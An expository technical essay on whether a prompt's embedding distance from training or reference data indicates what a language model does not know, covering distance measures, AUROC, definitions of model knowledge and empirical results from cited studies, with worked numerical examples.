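# Whether distance from training data tracks what a language model does not know

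## What do "distance from training data" and "not knowing" mean?

A large language model answers a factual question from its parameters, the numbers set by training it on a large body of text. When the parameters do not hold the relevant fact, the model often produces a false statement that reads as fluently as a true one, which researchers call a hallucination. One safeguard is abstention, in which the system declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". To abstain usefully, the system needs a way to identify which questions it should decline.

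Some systems compare the prompt with a collection of reference texts and decline to answer if it is too far from them, on the assumption that an unfamiliar prompt asks for something the model does not know. Testing that assumption requires a measure of distance and a measure of knowledge. Researchers use several of each, and two measures of either can give opposite results for the same prompt.

### Embeddings and reference sets

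To calculate distances between texts, the system first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studies models that summarise and translate. In these models, the encoder is the half of the network that reads the input, and its final layer produces a vector for each input token (a word or part of a word). The input's embedding is the plain average of those vectors. The output text gets an embedding in the same way, from the half of the network that writes it.

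*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) computes embeddings differently, for a model used to find security flaws in program code. It takes the vector of a single marker at the start of the input from every layer, because earlier research had found general syntax in the lower layers and task-specific features in the higher ones. One prompt therefore has many possible embeddings, and it may be near the reference texts in one layer and far from them in another.

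The system measures distance from a collection of texts called the reference set. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 BBC news articles with short summaries, taken from their summariser's training data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists the need for training data as a drawback of this family of methods. For a general-purpose model, the reference set is often only a substitute for the training data.

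An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or population than the reference set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) explains that in image recognition, out-of-distribution pictures usually show kinds of object for which the classifier has no label. The classifier cannot label these pictures correctly, so the unfamiliar pictures are also ones it does not know. A language model has no fixed list of labels, so an input can be unfamiliar without being beyond what the model knows. For example, Ren and colleagues count a CNN article as out-of-distribution for a summariser trained on BBC articles because it comes from a different source, but the model may still be able to summarise it. They call this a "near" shift, and the shift to forum posts and chat transcripts a "far" one.

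### Three formulas for distance

The Mahalanobis distance compares a text with the centre of the reference set and takes account of the set's shape. Ren and colleagues fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the reference embeddings. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. For a prompt with embedding z, the score is

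MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The formula scales the prompt's deviation from the mean down in directions where the reference texts vary a lot and up in directions where they vary little, then squares the components and adds them. The result is the squared distance. Ren and colleagues and Vashurin and colleagues both leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking of prompts. A high score means that the fitted bell curve gives the prompt a low probability.

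For example, if the reference texts have a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between the axes, then the point (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis score of 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has a score of 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance (1.5 against 3), but its Mahalanobis score marks it as more unusual because reference texts are rarely that far from the mean in its direction.

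Some prompts are odd by any standard, and a plain Mahalanobis score cannot separate that general oddness from distance to one particular domain. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts it. Ren and colleagues fit a second Gaussian to a broad background collection (for summarisation, C4, a large set of English web pages) and compute

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

where MD₀ is the distance to the background. A negative score means that the prompt resembles the reference domain more than it resembles text in general, and a positive score points the other way. Suppose that the background in the example also has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along both axes. The point (3, 0) is then 2.25 from the background as well, and its relative score is 0. The point (0, 1.5) is only 0.56 from the background, so its relative score stays high, at about 8.44.

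Both formulas rest on a Gaussian with a single centre. If a reference set consists of recipes and court judgments, its mean lies somewhere between the two clumps, and a text that lands there scores close to zero although nothing in the set resembles it. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test for the bell-curve shape on their own embeddings, class by class, and the embeddings failed it. Their alternative drops the assumption and measures the distance from an input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. Ievtushenko and colleagues use a close relative, which averages over the k nearest neighbours n₁ to nₖ:

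Dₖ(x) = 1 − (1/k) · [cos(x, n₁) + … + cos(x, nₖ)]

The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With k = 3 and cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A text counts as near if the reference set contains a few very similar texts, even if it is far from the centre of the set. The choice of k is open, and Ievtushenko and colleagues tried eight values from 1 to 100.

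The cosine works less well on raw embeddings because they tend to point in much the same direction whatever the texts are about, and a few high-variance features dominate the comparison. In program code, those features can be surface syntax or a project's naming habits. Ievtushenko and colleagues therefore "whiten" the embeddings first, which means subtracting the mean, removing the correlations between directions and rescaling so that every direction has about equal variance. In the two-dimensional example, whitening halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The point (3, 0) becomes (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) becomes (0, 3). Their ordinary squared lengths are now 2.25 and 9, the same as their earlier Mahalanobis scores.

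Whatever the formula, a system that abstains needs a cut-off between near and far. Sun and colleagues set it so that a large share of inputs from the training distribution, typically 95%, counts as near. They see an advantage in needing no examples of unfamiliar inputs to do this. But they also don't check whether the network answers correctly on either side of the cut-off when setting it. The cut-off therefore separates ordinary inputs from unusual ones, and using it to separate what the network knows from what it doesn't requires a further assumption.

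### What an AUROC figure measures

Studies of distance usually report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and it doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. An AUROC of 1.0 means that the score ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves.

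Everything depends on what the researcher counts as positive. Take six invented prompts, with the distance score of each, its source and the quality of the model's answer:

| Prompt | Distance | Source | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | other | wrong |
| B | 0.8 | other | right |
| C | 0.6 | other | right |
| D | 0.4 | same as reference set | right |
| E | 0.3 | same as reference set | right |
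| F | 0.1 | same as reference set | wrong |

If the positive cases are the prompts from another source, there are three positives and three negatives, which make nine pairs. A, B and C all have larger distances than D, E and F, so the AUROC is 1.0, which means the distances separate the two sources perfectly. If the positive cases are the wrong answers, the positives are A and F, and there are eight pairs. A has a larger distance than all four correctly answered prompts and F has a larger distance than none of them, so the same distances give an AUROC of 4/8, or 0.5, which is no better than chance at detecting errors.

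Ievtushenko and colleagues use AUROC to measure both how well a method ranks unfamiliar samples and how well it ranks incorrect predictions. Ren and colleagues' figures for out-of-distribution detection measure only how well a method separates samples by source. A high AUROC on that task is evidence about what the model does not know only if the unfamiliar prompts are also the ones it gets wrong.

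### Four tests of knowing a fact

Research on language models has used the word "know" loosely. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared five philosophical definitions of knowledge with the field's practice and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who preferred different definitions. One definition counts a true belief as knowledge if it fits with the believer's other beliefs. Another also requires justification. Neither counts a lucky guess as knowledge, which is a problem for any test that only marks answers right or wrong.

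One question shows how much the result can depend on the test. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model with published parameters, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses, with "Volvo" also acceptable. But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

The simplest test of whether a model knows a fact is to sample one answer and check whether it is correct. Gemma gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, so a single answer will most likely be "BMW", which is wrong, and we would conclude that the model does not know. Much early work used this kind of test, counting a fact as known if the model correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a right answer may be a guess. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points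 out that a wrong answer does not establish that the knowledge is missing either, since the next sample from the same model may be right.

Repeated sampling deals with part of this. The tester asks the same question many times, with the model choosing its words partly at random, and counts the right answers. The tester must then decide how many right answers are enough. If most must be right, Gemma does not know who makes the B58. If one is enough, the result depends on the number of attempts. Assuming the samples are independent and "Volvo" is the only right answer with a noticeable probability, it appears at least once about 18% of the time in 16 attempts, about 54% of the time in 64, and almost always in 1,000. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, which included "Volvo" but not "Volvo Buses". They suggest that "Volvo" may have come up only because the question contains the word.

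The third test varies the wording. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is __" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with Hamburg. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) calls knowledge "prompt-agnostic" if the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold, set higher than one half, under every wording. Knowledge is "prompt-sensitive" if the model does so under only some wordings. A fact is inside the boundary if at least one wording succeeds, and outside it otherwise. Gemma's knowledge of the B58 cannot be prompt-agnostic, because the wording above fails. A question about "the B58 bus" might succeed, since it rules out the engine, and the fact would then be inside the boundary. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question to save computation, so their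 data don't show whether another wording would succeed.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines a boundary for each of the two standards. The outward boundary contains the facts that a model gets right under every wording a tester has tried. The parametric boundary is wider and contains the facts it would get right under at least one possible wording. A tester can observe the outward boundary but has to infer the parametric one, because no one can try every wording, and a model that fails under ten may succeed under an eleventh.

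In the last test, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers, rather than only by the answers it produces. They collect plausible answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and compute the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is nearly the AUROC calculation again, applied to the candidate answers to one question. A fraction of 1 is perfect knowledge. The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model gives to its own words, or internal, based on a probe. The probe is a small classifier trained to estimate from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

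The B58 question has two correct candidate answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of producing it ranks three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer is true, and scoring by the probability of "True", ranks five correctly. The probe ranks all eight correctly. By the probe's standard, the model fully knows that the maker is Volvo Buses, even though it answers "BMW" about three times in four.

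Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers better than any score built from its visible probabilities. Over about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal score measured on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best probability-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, yet the internal score ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate.

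These figures support the claim that models encode more knowledge than their answers show, but the probe does not measure that knowledge directly. Ranking the correct answer first is easier than recognizing it as correct. In the B58 example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, the highest of the six candidates but below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no judge it would have rejected them all. The strict version of the measure is also fragile, as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge, because one mislabelled candidate can make a model with perfect knowledge of a fact appear to lack it. The models tested were small, so these figures don't show how large the gap is in larger models.

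### Why a measured boundary moves

The knowledge boundary is the division between questions a model can answer reliably from its own parameters and questions it cannot. Any measurement of it depends on how the tester samples the model's answers. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models to abstain. The method samples K answers to each training question, normally 16, and marks the question as within the boundary if at least one is correct. Huang and colleagues caution that the result depends on the model's current state, K and the decoding settings, and that a lack of correct answers among the samples does not prove that the knowledge is absent from the parameters.

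The arithmetic bears them out. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that K independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴷ. A question can therefore land beyond the boundary although p is well above zero. Working backwards from a run of failures gives an upper limit on p, which Huang and colleagues compute at 95% confidence:

| Attempts, all of them wrong | Largest success rate still compatible with the result |
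|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 16 | 17.1% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |

Sixteen wrong answers in a row thus leave room for a model that is right about one time in six.

Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into words. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token at each step, so an answer that starts with an unlikely word never appears, however many times the tester asks. Random sampling can produce such answers, and a higher "temperature" setting makes them more frequent. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and Gekhman and colleagues at 1, so one group could classify a fact as known to a model while the other classified it as unknown to the same model.

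Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which also affects which facts they can produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) classifies facts by whether a model has encoded them and whether it can produce them with and without this "thinking". In an encoding failure (an empty shelf), the model has not encoded the fact, and thinking does not help. In a recall failure (a lost key), the model has encoded the fact but cannot produce it even with thinking. A model can produce some other facts only after thinking, so these move from not known to known when a user switches the reasoning on. A model also gets a few answers right without having encoded the fact, by inferring them from other things it knows or making an educated guess.

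Even a model's own "I don't know" is an unreliable sign that it doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues took questions that a Llama model had declined to answer and sampled more responses to them. When the model attempted an answer, it was rarely correct on many of the questions, but it was correct more than half the time on some and nearly always on a few. The model could consult documents, so the result is more about its ability to answer than about its stored knowledge. Still, it shows that a single refusal, like a single error, is only one of the responses a model might give to the same question.

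"Knowing" has to be defined by convention, and a strict definition suits the question of when a system should abstain. Under the definition used here, a model knows a fact if it reliably gives the right answer, across repeated samples and reworded questions, without outside help. Someone who types a question sees one sampled answer to one wording, so they can't use knowledge that surfaces once in 1,000 attempts or only under a probe. By this standard, Gemma does not know who makes the Volvo B58. Researchers still have to choose how often an answer must be right to count as reliable, and different thresholds give somewhat different boundaries between known and unknown facts.

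### Where distance and knowledge disagree

A prompt can be near the training data or far from it, and the model can know the answer or not. A distance test is correct when it lets through a near prompt that the model can answer or flags a far prompt that it can't. A miss is a near prompt that the test lets through although the model does not know the answer. A false alarm is a far prompt that the test flags although the model would have answered it correctly. A stricter limit on distance catches some of the misses but adds false alarms.

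The examples below assume that the reference set consists of plainly worded English quiz questions and that the embedding places text-message spelling far from them. They also assume that the model can read such spelling but has never learned who ran a particular village post office.

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | "What is the capital of France?" The system answers, correctly. | Miss: "Who was the postmaster of Kirkby Malham in 1931?" The system answers, and the name is probably an invention. |
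| Far | False alarm: "wots da capitl of frnce m8" The system declines, although the model would have said Paris. | "hu woz postmastr of kirkby malham in 1931 m8" The system declines, and the model had no answer to give. |

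## Why might distance be expected to reveal ignorance?

Misses and false alarms are possible, but there is a reasonable argument for expecting distance and ignorance to go together. It has three premises:

1. A model knows only what its training data supported.
2. The support for an answer lies in texts that are similar to the question.
3. The embedding places texts close together if they are similar in the way that matters for the answer.

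If all three hold, any question the model can answer has similar texts in the training data, and its embedding lies close to theirs. The model therefore can't answer a question whose embedding is far from that of every training text.

A system that abstains only on far prompts also relies on the reverse claim, that the model knows the answers to near prompts, because it answers all of those. The premises imply that a known fact has similar texts in the training data, but they do not establish the reverse. A question can have similar texts there without any of them containing its answer, and even if one does, the model may not have learned it. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, give an example that uses the same texts for two tasks. Their model could tell posts on a bicycle forum from posts on a theoretical computer science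 forum, but it did no better than chance at telling whether a post was written before or after noon. The posts were almost equally similar to the training data in both tasks.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. False alarms count against "far means unknown", and misses count against "near means known".

The premise about training data is the safest of the three. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) states that a language model's "knowledge" must ultimately derive from its training data. The researchers trained a model on invented facts until it had memorised them, so that they knew which examples each fact came from. But "supported" has to include inference. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues looked for the training passages that most affected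 a model's answer about a Dutchman's native language. The top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a plausible guess. A model can therefore answer a question even if no training text states the answer, and the premise does not identify which texts provided the support.

### The case from distance awareness

The best theoretical reason for caution on inputs far from the training data comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They study classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Their example is a weather chatbot trained on weather questions, each labeled with what the user wants. Users can type anything, but the training data gives no information about the right response to inputs outside the weather domain. Liu and colleagues ask what probabilities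 the classifier should give its labels for those inputs.

They grade predictions with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. If a classifier gives its K labels the probabilities p₁ to p_K, and the correct label is y, the score is

(p₁² + … + p_K²) − 2p_y + 1

and lower is better. Because the classifier has learned nothing about inputs outside its domain, Liu and colleagues minimise the worst case. This amounts to assuming that an opponent sees the prediction and then picks the correct label so as to make the score as bad as possible.

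With four labels, a classifier that gives 97% to one label and 1% to each of the others scores about 0.001 if it is right and 1.92 if it is wrong, and the opponent will make it wrong. A classifier that gives 25% to each label scores 0.75 whatever the opponent picks. Any other prediction gives some label less than 25%, and the opponent can raise the score above 0.75 by picking that label. The uniform prediction, which expresses maximum uncertainty, therefore has the best worst-case score (it is the minimax solution).

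An input may be only partly likely to come from the training domain. The best prediction is then a weighted average:

p(y|x) = p_in(y|x) · P(in) + (1/K) · (1 − P(in))

Here p_in is what the classifier learned from its training data, and P(in) is the probability that the input comes from the training domain. If the classifier gives a label 97% but the message has only a 20% chance of being about the weather, the label's final probability is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.25, or about 39%.

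To estimate P(in), a classifier needs a good measure of how far an input is from the training data. Liu and colleagues call a classifier distance aware if its uncertainty changes steadily with that distance. Ordinary classifiers are not distance aware, because they calculate confidence from an input's distance to the boundaries between labels. They are therefore confident about an input that is far from every boundary, even if it is also far from all the training examples. To fix this, Liu and colleagues use a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, and they limit how much the earlier layers can stretch or squeeze distances.

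This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the classifier would be wrong on far inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer treatment of the same idea, calls the uniform prediction conservative. The argument for it assumes that the correct labels outside the domain are as unfavourable as possible and that all labels differ in meaning. A classifier that has learned to recognise trucks may never have seen a pickup truck, but "truck" is still a sensible answer. In the four-label example, the confident prediction has a better average score than the uniform one if it is right on more than about 61% of the far inputs.

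The argument also assumes a suitable distance. For sentences, Liu and colleagues want one that reflects similarity of meaning rather than the number of tokens that differ. Under such a measure, a question about the capital of France in text-message spelling would be close to the same question in standard spelling, and the false alarm would disappear. The embedding must then preserve this distance approximately. If d is the distance in meaning between two inputs, and h(x) is the embedding of an input, the requirement is

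L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂)

for two positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower limit stops the network from giving different inputs the same embedding, and the upper limit stops trivial changes from moving an input a long way. Liu and colleagues accept that a network can't preserve distances strictly in practice, since it usually compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions.

Even if the distance is ideal, the theory does not support the claim that a model knows the answer for inputs near its training data. For those inputs, the formula keeps the classifier's own prediction, including any uncertainty or error in it.

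### When the embedding loses the relevant difference

A network learns features that help with its training task, and these may not include the features that would mark an input as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs. The network needs only features that dogs largely share to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and the embeddings of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

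Li and colleagues call such features indistinguishable. To measure how much this matters in larger classifiers, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using labelled embeddings of both. An ordinary distance test has no access to the unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets, and Li and colleagues conclude that no method using those embeddings could. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But if the embeddings don't contain the difference at all, changing the distance formula won't help.

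In other cases the embedding captures what makes an input unfamiliar, but variation in irrelevant features hides it. Suppose an embedding has 100 independent features, scaled so that each contributes 1 on average to the Mahalanobis score of a familiar input. Familiar inputs then score about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. An unfamiliar input that is three standard deviations from the mean on one feature and ordinary on the other 99 scores about 108, which is within the normal range. On the one relevant feature alone, it would score 9, which only about 0.3% of familiar inputs exceed.

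Li and colleagues tested this by keeping only the combinations of features that best separated the familiar images from a given unfamiliar set. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse for others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Neither relative Mahalanobis distance nor scale solved the problem. The largest model, trained on internet-scale image data, still had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on the hardest comparison.

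These experiments mostly concern image classifiers, and they test whether a method can detect inputs from a different distribution. Inferring that the model is ignorant about those inputs takes a further step. That step is safe for the dogs because none of the classifier's three labels fits them. It is less safe in Li and colleagues' main language example. They tested a model trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences on another dataset of sentence pairs, and its confidence did not reveal the change of dataset. But the new dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model could be both confident and correct. The experiment also tested the model's confidence in its outputs, not embedding distance.

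Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about text embeddings in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with a public training corpus, for "semantic duplicates" of test problems, meaning texts that pose the same task in other words or otherwise supply what is needed to solve it. For problems from the programming site CodeForces, the nearest text was a duplicate in only 28.4% of cases, although 75.9% of the problems had a duplicate among their 100 nearest texts from each training dataset. A cosine similarity above 0.8 made a duplicate likely, but between 15% and 40% of such pairs were not duplicates. These figures rely on a language model to identify duplicates, and it missed some. Still, they show that a close embedding is useful evidence of shared content but does not guarantee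 it.

### Where a language model finds its support

The premise that support for a model's answer lies in similar training texts is more plausible for facts than for reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents affected two language models' answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions per model. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million.

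For mathematics questions, the influential documents often showed how to do a similar calculation. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope questions that had different numbers, and some of these documents contained code. A question with unusual numbers may therefore have no close match in the training data, even though the model has learned the method from many documents. How close those documents are to the question depends on whether the embedding represents the method or the wording and numbers.

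Factual questions fit the premise better, but not perfectly. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web pages, and tested about 5,400 facts. For 82.6% of them, a passage stating the fact was among the ten nearest matches under a standard text embedding. This is good evidence that passages stating a fact tend to lie near a question about it, although each search query included the right answer as well as the question, and a distance test has only the question.

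The passages nearest in the embedding often weren't the ones that influenced the model most. Chang and colleagues gave the trained model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. Passages selected by text embedding raised the probability of the right answer by 0.54% on average, compared with 2.11% for passages selected by estimated influence. Some influential passages never mentioned the fact and only made a name or a type of answer more likely. For example, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the passage ranked most influential was about a different Alemayehu. However, a model may already have learned what the most relevant passages say, in which case further training on them changes little. As models grew, the texts that influenced them more closely matched the texts that state the fact, so the premise may hold better for larger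 models than for this one.

Nearby texts can help little if they lack the needed content. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on problems from a reasoning benchmark, or on reworded versions of them, and its accuracy on the benchmark rose by about 20 percentage points. Training on the closest non-duplicate texts from the corpus barely changed its accuracy. But even the closest of these had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so nearer texts might still help.

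### Measuring from a chosen reference set

For most language models, nobody outside the developer can measure distance from the training data. *LUNA* (2023), which presents a framework for analysing language models, describes their training data as often inaccessible or too large to explore. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) also notes that such large corpora make it difficult to establish what a model has not seen. Researchers sometimes use texts published after the training data ends, but those texts are no longer new when the next model is released. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to the test stories. The researchers could be confident that typos were unfamiliar to this model, but the training data of a general-purpose model contains many of them.

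Researchers can search an open corpus, but if almost every prompt has near neighbours in it, distance from the full corpus can't do much to separate what the model knows from what it doesn't. Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, and still found a semantic duplicate for every problem in one set of basic Python exercises. Yauney and colleagues compared benchmark questions with two entire pretraining corpora, and they suggest that all their benchmarks may be so similar to the corpora that the remaining differences don't matter. They also found that which benchmarks were closest depended on the measure of similarity.

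Practitioners therefore choose a smaller reference set, usually the texts the system is meant to handle. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) define "in-distribution" by the task's dataset rather than by the pretraining data. They used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to measure distances from a collection of newsgroup posts. Without further training, distance separated these posts from a set of sentence pairs with an AUROC of 1.000.

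We can't learn anything from that result about what RoBERTa knows. The researchers had not trained it on the newsgroup posts, so the separation can't reflect a difference between texts it was trained on and texts it wasn't. If they had used the sentence pairs as the reference set instead, the newsgroup posts would have been far away, with no change to the model. Uppaal and colleagues' test is also much less reliable at recognising a new topic within a dataset than at recognising a change of dataset, which it does very well. With some categories of news as the reference set and others as the unfamiliar texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.550, and nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.816.

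Text far from a model's fine-tuning data may still have been covered in pretraining. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes a way to detect out-of-distribution text using a model fine-tuned on a specialist dataset. That dataset counts as in-distribution, and the original pretrained model represents everything else, on the reasoning that the pretrained model approximates human language in general. Under this definition, a common fact from pretraining can be out-of-distribution even though the fine-tuned model knows it well.

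A random sample of the real pretraining data would be a better reference set for studying knowledge, but it would omit most rare facts. If five documents in the corpus state a fact, a 1% sample has about a 5% chance of including any of them. With 100 such documents, the chance is about 63%. A question can therefore be far from everything in the sample even though the corpus contains its answer several times.

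An operator can use distance from a chosen reference set to detect that a prompt is unlike the texts the system was built for. If the developer trained the model further on that set, a large distance also suggests that this training did little to prepare the model for the prompt. It doesn't show whether the model had already learned the answer in pretraining. To use distance as evidence of ignorance, the developer has to check it against the model's errors on questions like those users will ask.

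## Do language models err more on inputs far from their reference data?

In the example with six invented prompts, a distance score separated two sources perfectly but detected errors no better than chance. Among real scores, too, one may be better than another at separating datasets but worse at predicting which outputs are bad.

Ren and colleagues used their BBC-trained summariser to compare relative Mahalanobis distance with a simple classifier trained to tell the embeddings of BBC articles from those of general web text. The classifier was much better at separating CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.828 for the distance. The researchers then paid people to rate the quality of 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources. The classifier's scores correlated less strongly with these ratings than the distance did, at 0.233 against 0.336.

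A likely reason is that the classifier gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to chat transcripts, even though the summariser handled the news fairly well and the chats badly. The distance scores separated the two, placing the news between the reference data and the chats.

The correlation here is Kendall's τ. It takes all pairs of examples and subtracts the share that the score puts in the wrong order from the share that it puts in the right order. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.336 means that the nearer of two articles had the better summary about 67% of the time. But most of that success comes from comparing articles from different sources:

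| Source of the articles | Average rating (1 is best) | τ between nearness and rating |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 0.698 | 0.015 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.624 | −0.033 |
| Reddit stories | 0.450 | 0.017 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.376 | 0.133 |
| All four together | 0.537 | 0.336 |

With 100 examples per source, a correlation must be at least about 0.13 to be clearly different from zero, and only the correlation for chat dialogues is that large. When the four sources are combined, about three quarters of the pairs contain examples from different sources. Distance orders many of those pairs correctly because the far sources also have poor summaries. It would therefore help an operator whose BBC summariser sometimes receives chat transcripts, but it would be almost no help in identifying bad summaries if every input were a BBC article.

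### A classifier that gets worse with distance

The best evidence for the assumption comes from Ievtushenko and colleagues, who trained classifiers to decide whether a C or C++ function contains a security flaw. Every flawed function in their data is paired with its repaired version, and the two often differ by only a few tokens, such as an added check on the size of an input. This pairing prevents some shortcuts, such as recognising a careless project's naming habits, because the same names appear in both versions. Exactly half of the functions are flawed, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

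The researchers kept 845 of their 8,065 pairs for testing. Just under half of these resembled the training data. Each of the others contained a new pattern of repair, came from a software project absent from the training data, or involved a flaw disclosed in 2024, later than those in the training data.

The main classifier was a fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small language model for program code. The researchers measured each test function's distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set and sorted the functions by that distance into ten groups of 169. Accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest, no better than guessing. The share of repaired functions that the classifier wrongly labelled as flawed rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

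That is a steep decline, but the AUROC for ranking errors was only 0.593. (The same kind of distance separated the unfamiliar code from the familiar with an average AUROC of up to 0.739.) Both results can hold because the decline compares the two extremes, while the AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one. Ievtushenko and colleagues also give the accuracy for broader bands: 71.6% for the nearest three groups and 53.4% for the farthest four. Since overall accuracy was 61.4%, the middle three groups must have averaged about 62%. In numbers of functions, this comes to roughly:

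| Distance from the training set | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest three groups | 363 | 144 |
| Middle three groups | 314 | 193 |
| Farthest four groups | 361 | 315 |

Suppose we draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The wrong answer comes from a farther band than the right one about 42% of the time and from a nearer band about 25% of the time. In the remaining 33%, both come from the same band. Counting these ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.586, close to the published figure. The farthest band contains almost half of the errors, but also about as many right answers as the nearest band.

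The paired design lowers the AUROC further. The two functions in a pair have opposite correct labels, so a classifier that gets exactly one of them right must have given both the same label. The published results imply that this happened in about 64% of the test pairs. The two functions share most of their text and therefore probably lie at similar distances from the reference data, so distance can do little to separate the right answer from the wrong one.

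Lucky guesses also limit how high the AUROC could go. As a rough model, suppose that the classifier knows the answer for some functions and tosses a coin for the rest. An accuracy of 61.4% then means that it knows 22.8% of the answers and guesses the other 77.2%, getting half of those right. A perfect detector of ignorance would rank every guess above every known answer, but it could not tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Its AUROC for errors would be

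(0.228 + 0.386/2) / 0.614 ≈ 0.69

By this estimate, distance scores about halfway between chance and the best achievable score, so 0.593 understates how well it tracks what the model does not know here. The correction matters much less for open-ended questions, because a model seldom guesses a name or a date correctly.

A system that used these distances to decide when to abstain would have to decline many inputs for a modest gain in accuracy. Declining the farthest four groups would raise accuracy on the remaining functions from 61% to about 67%. Reaching 71.6% would require declining 70% of all inputs.

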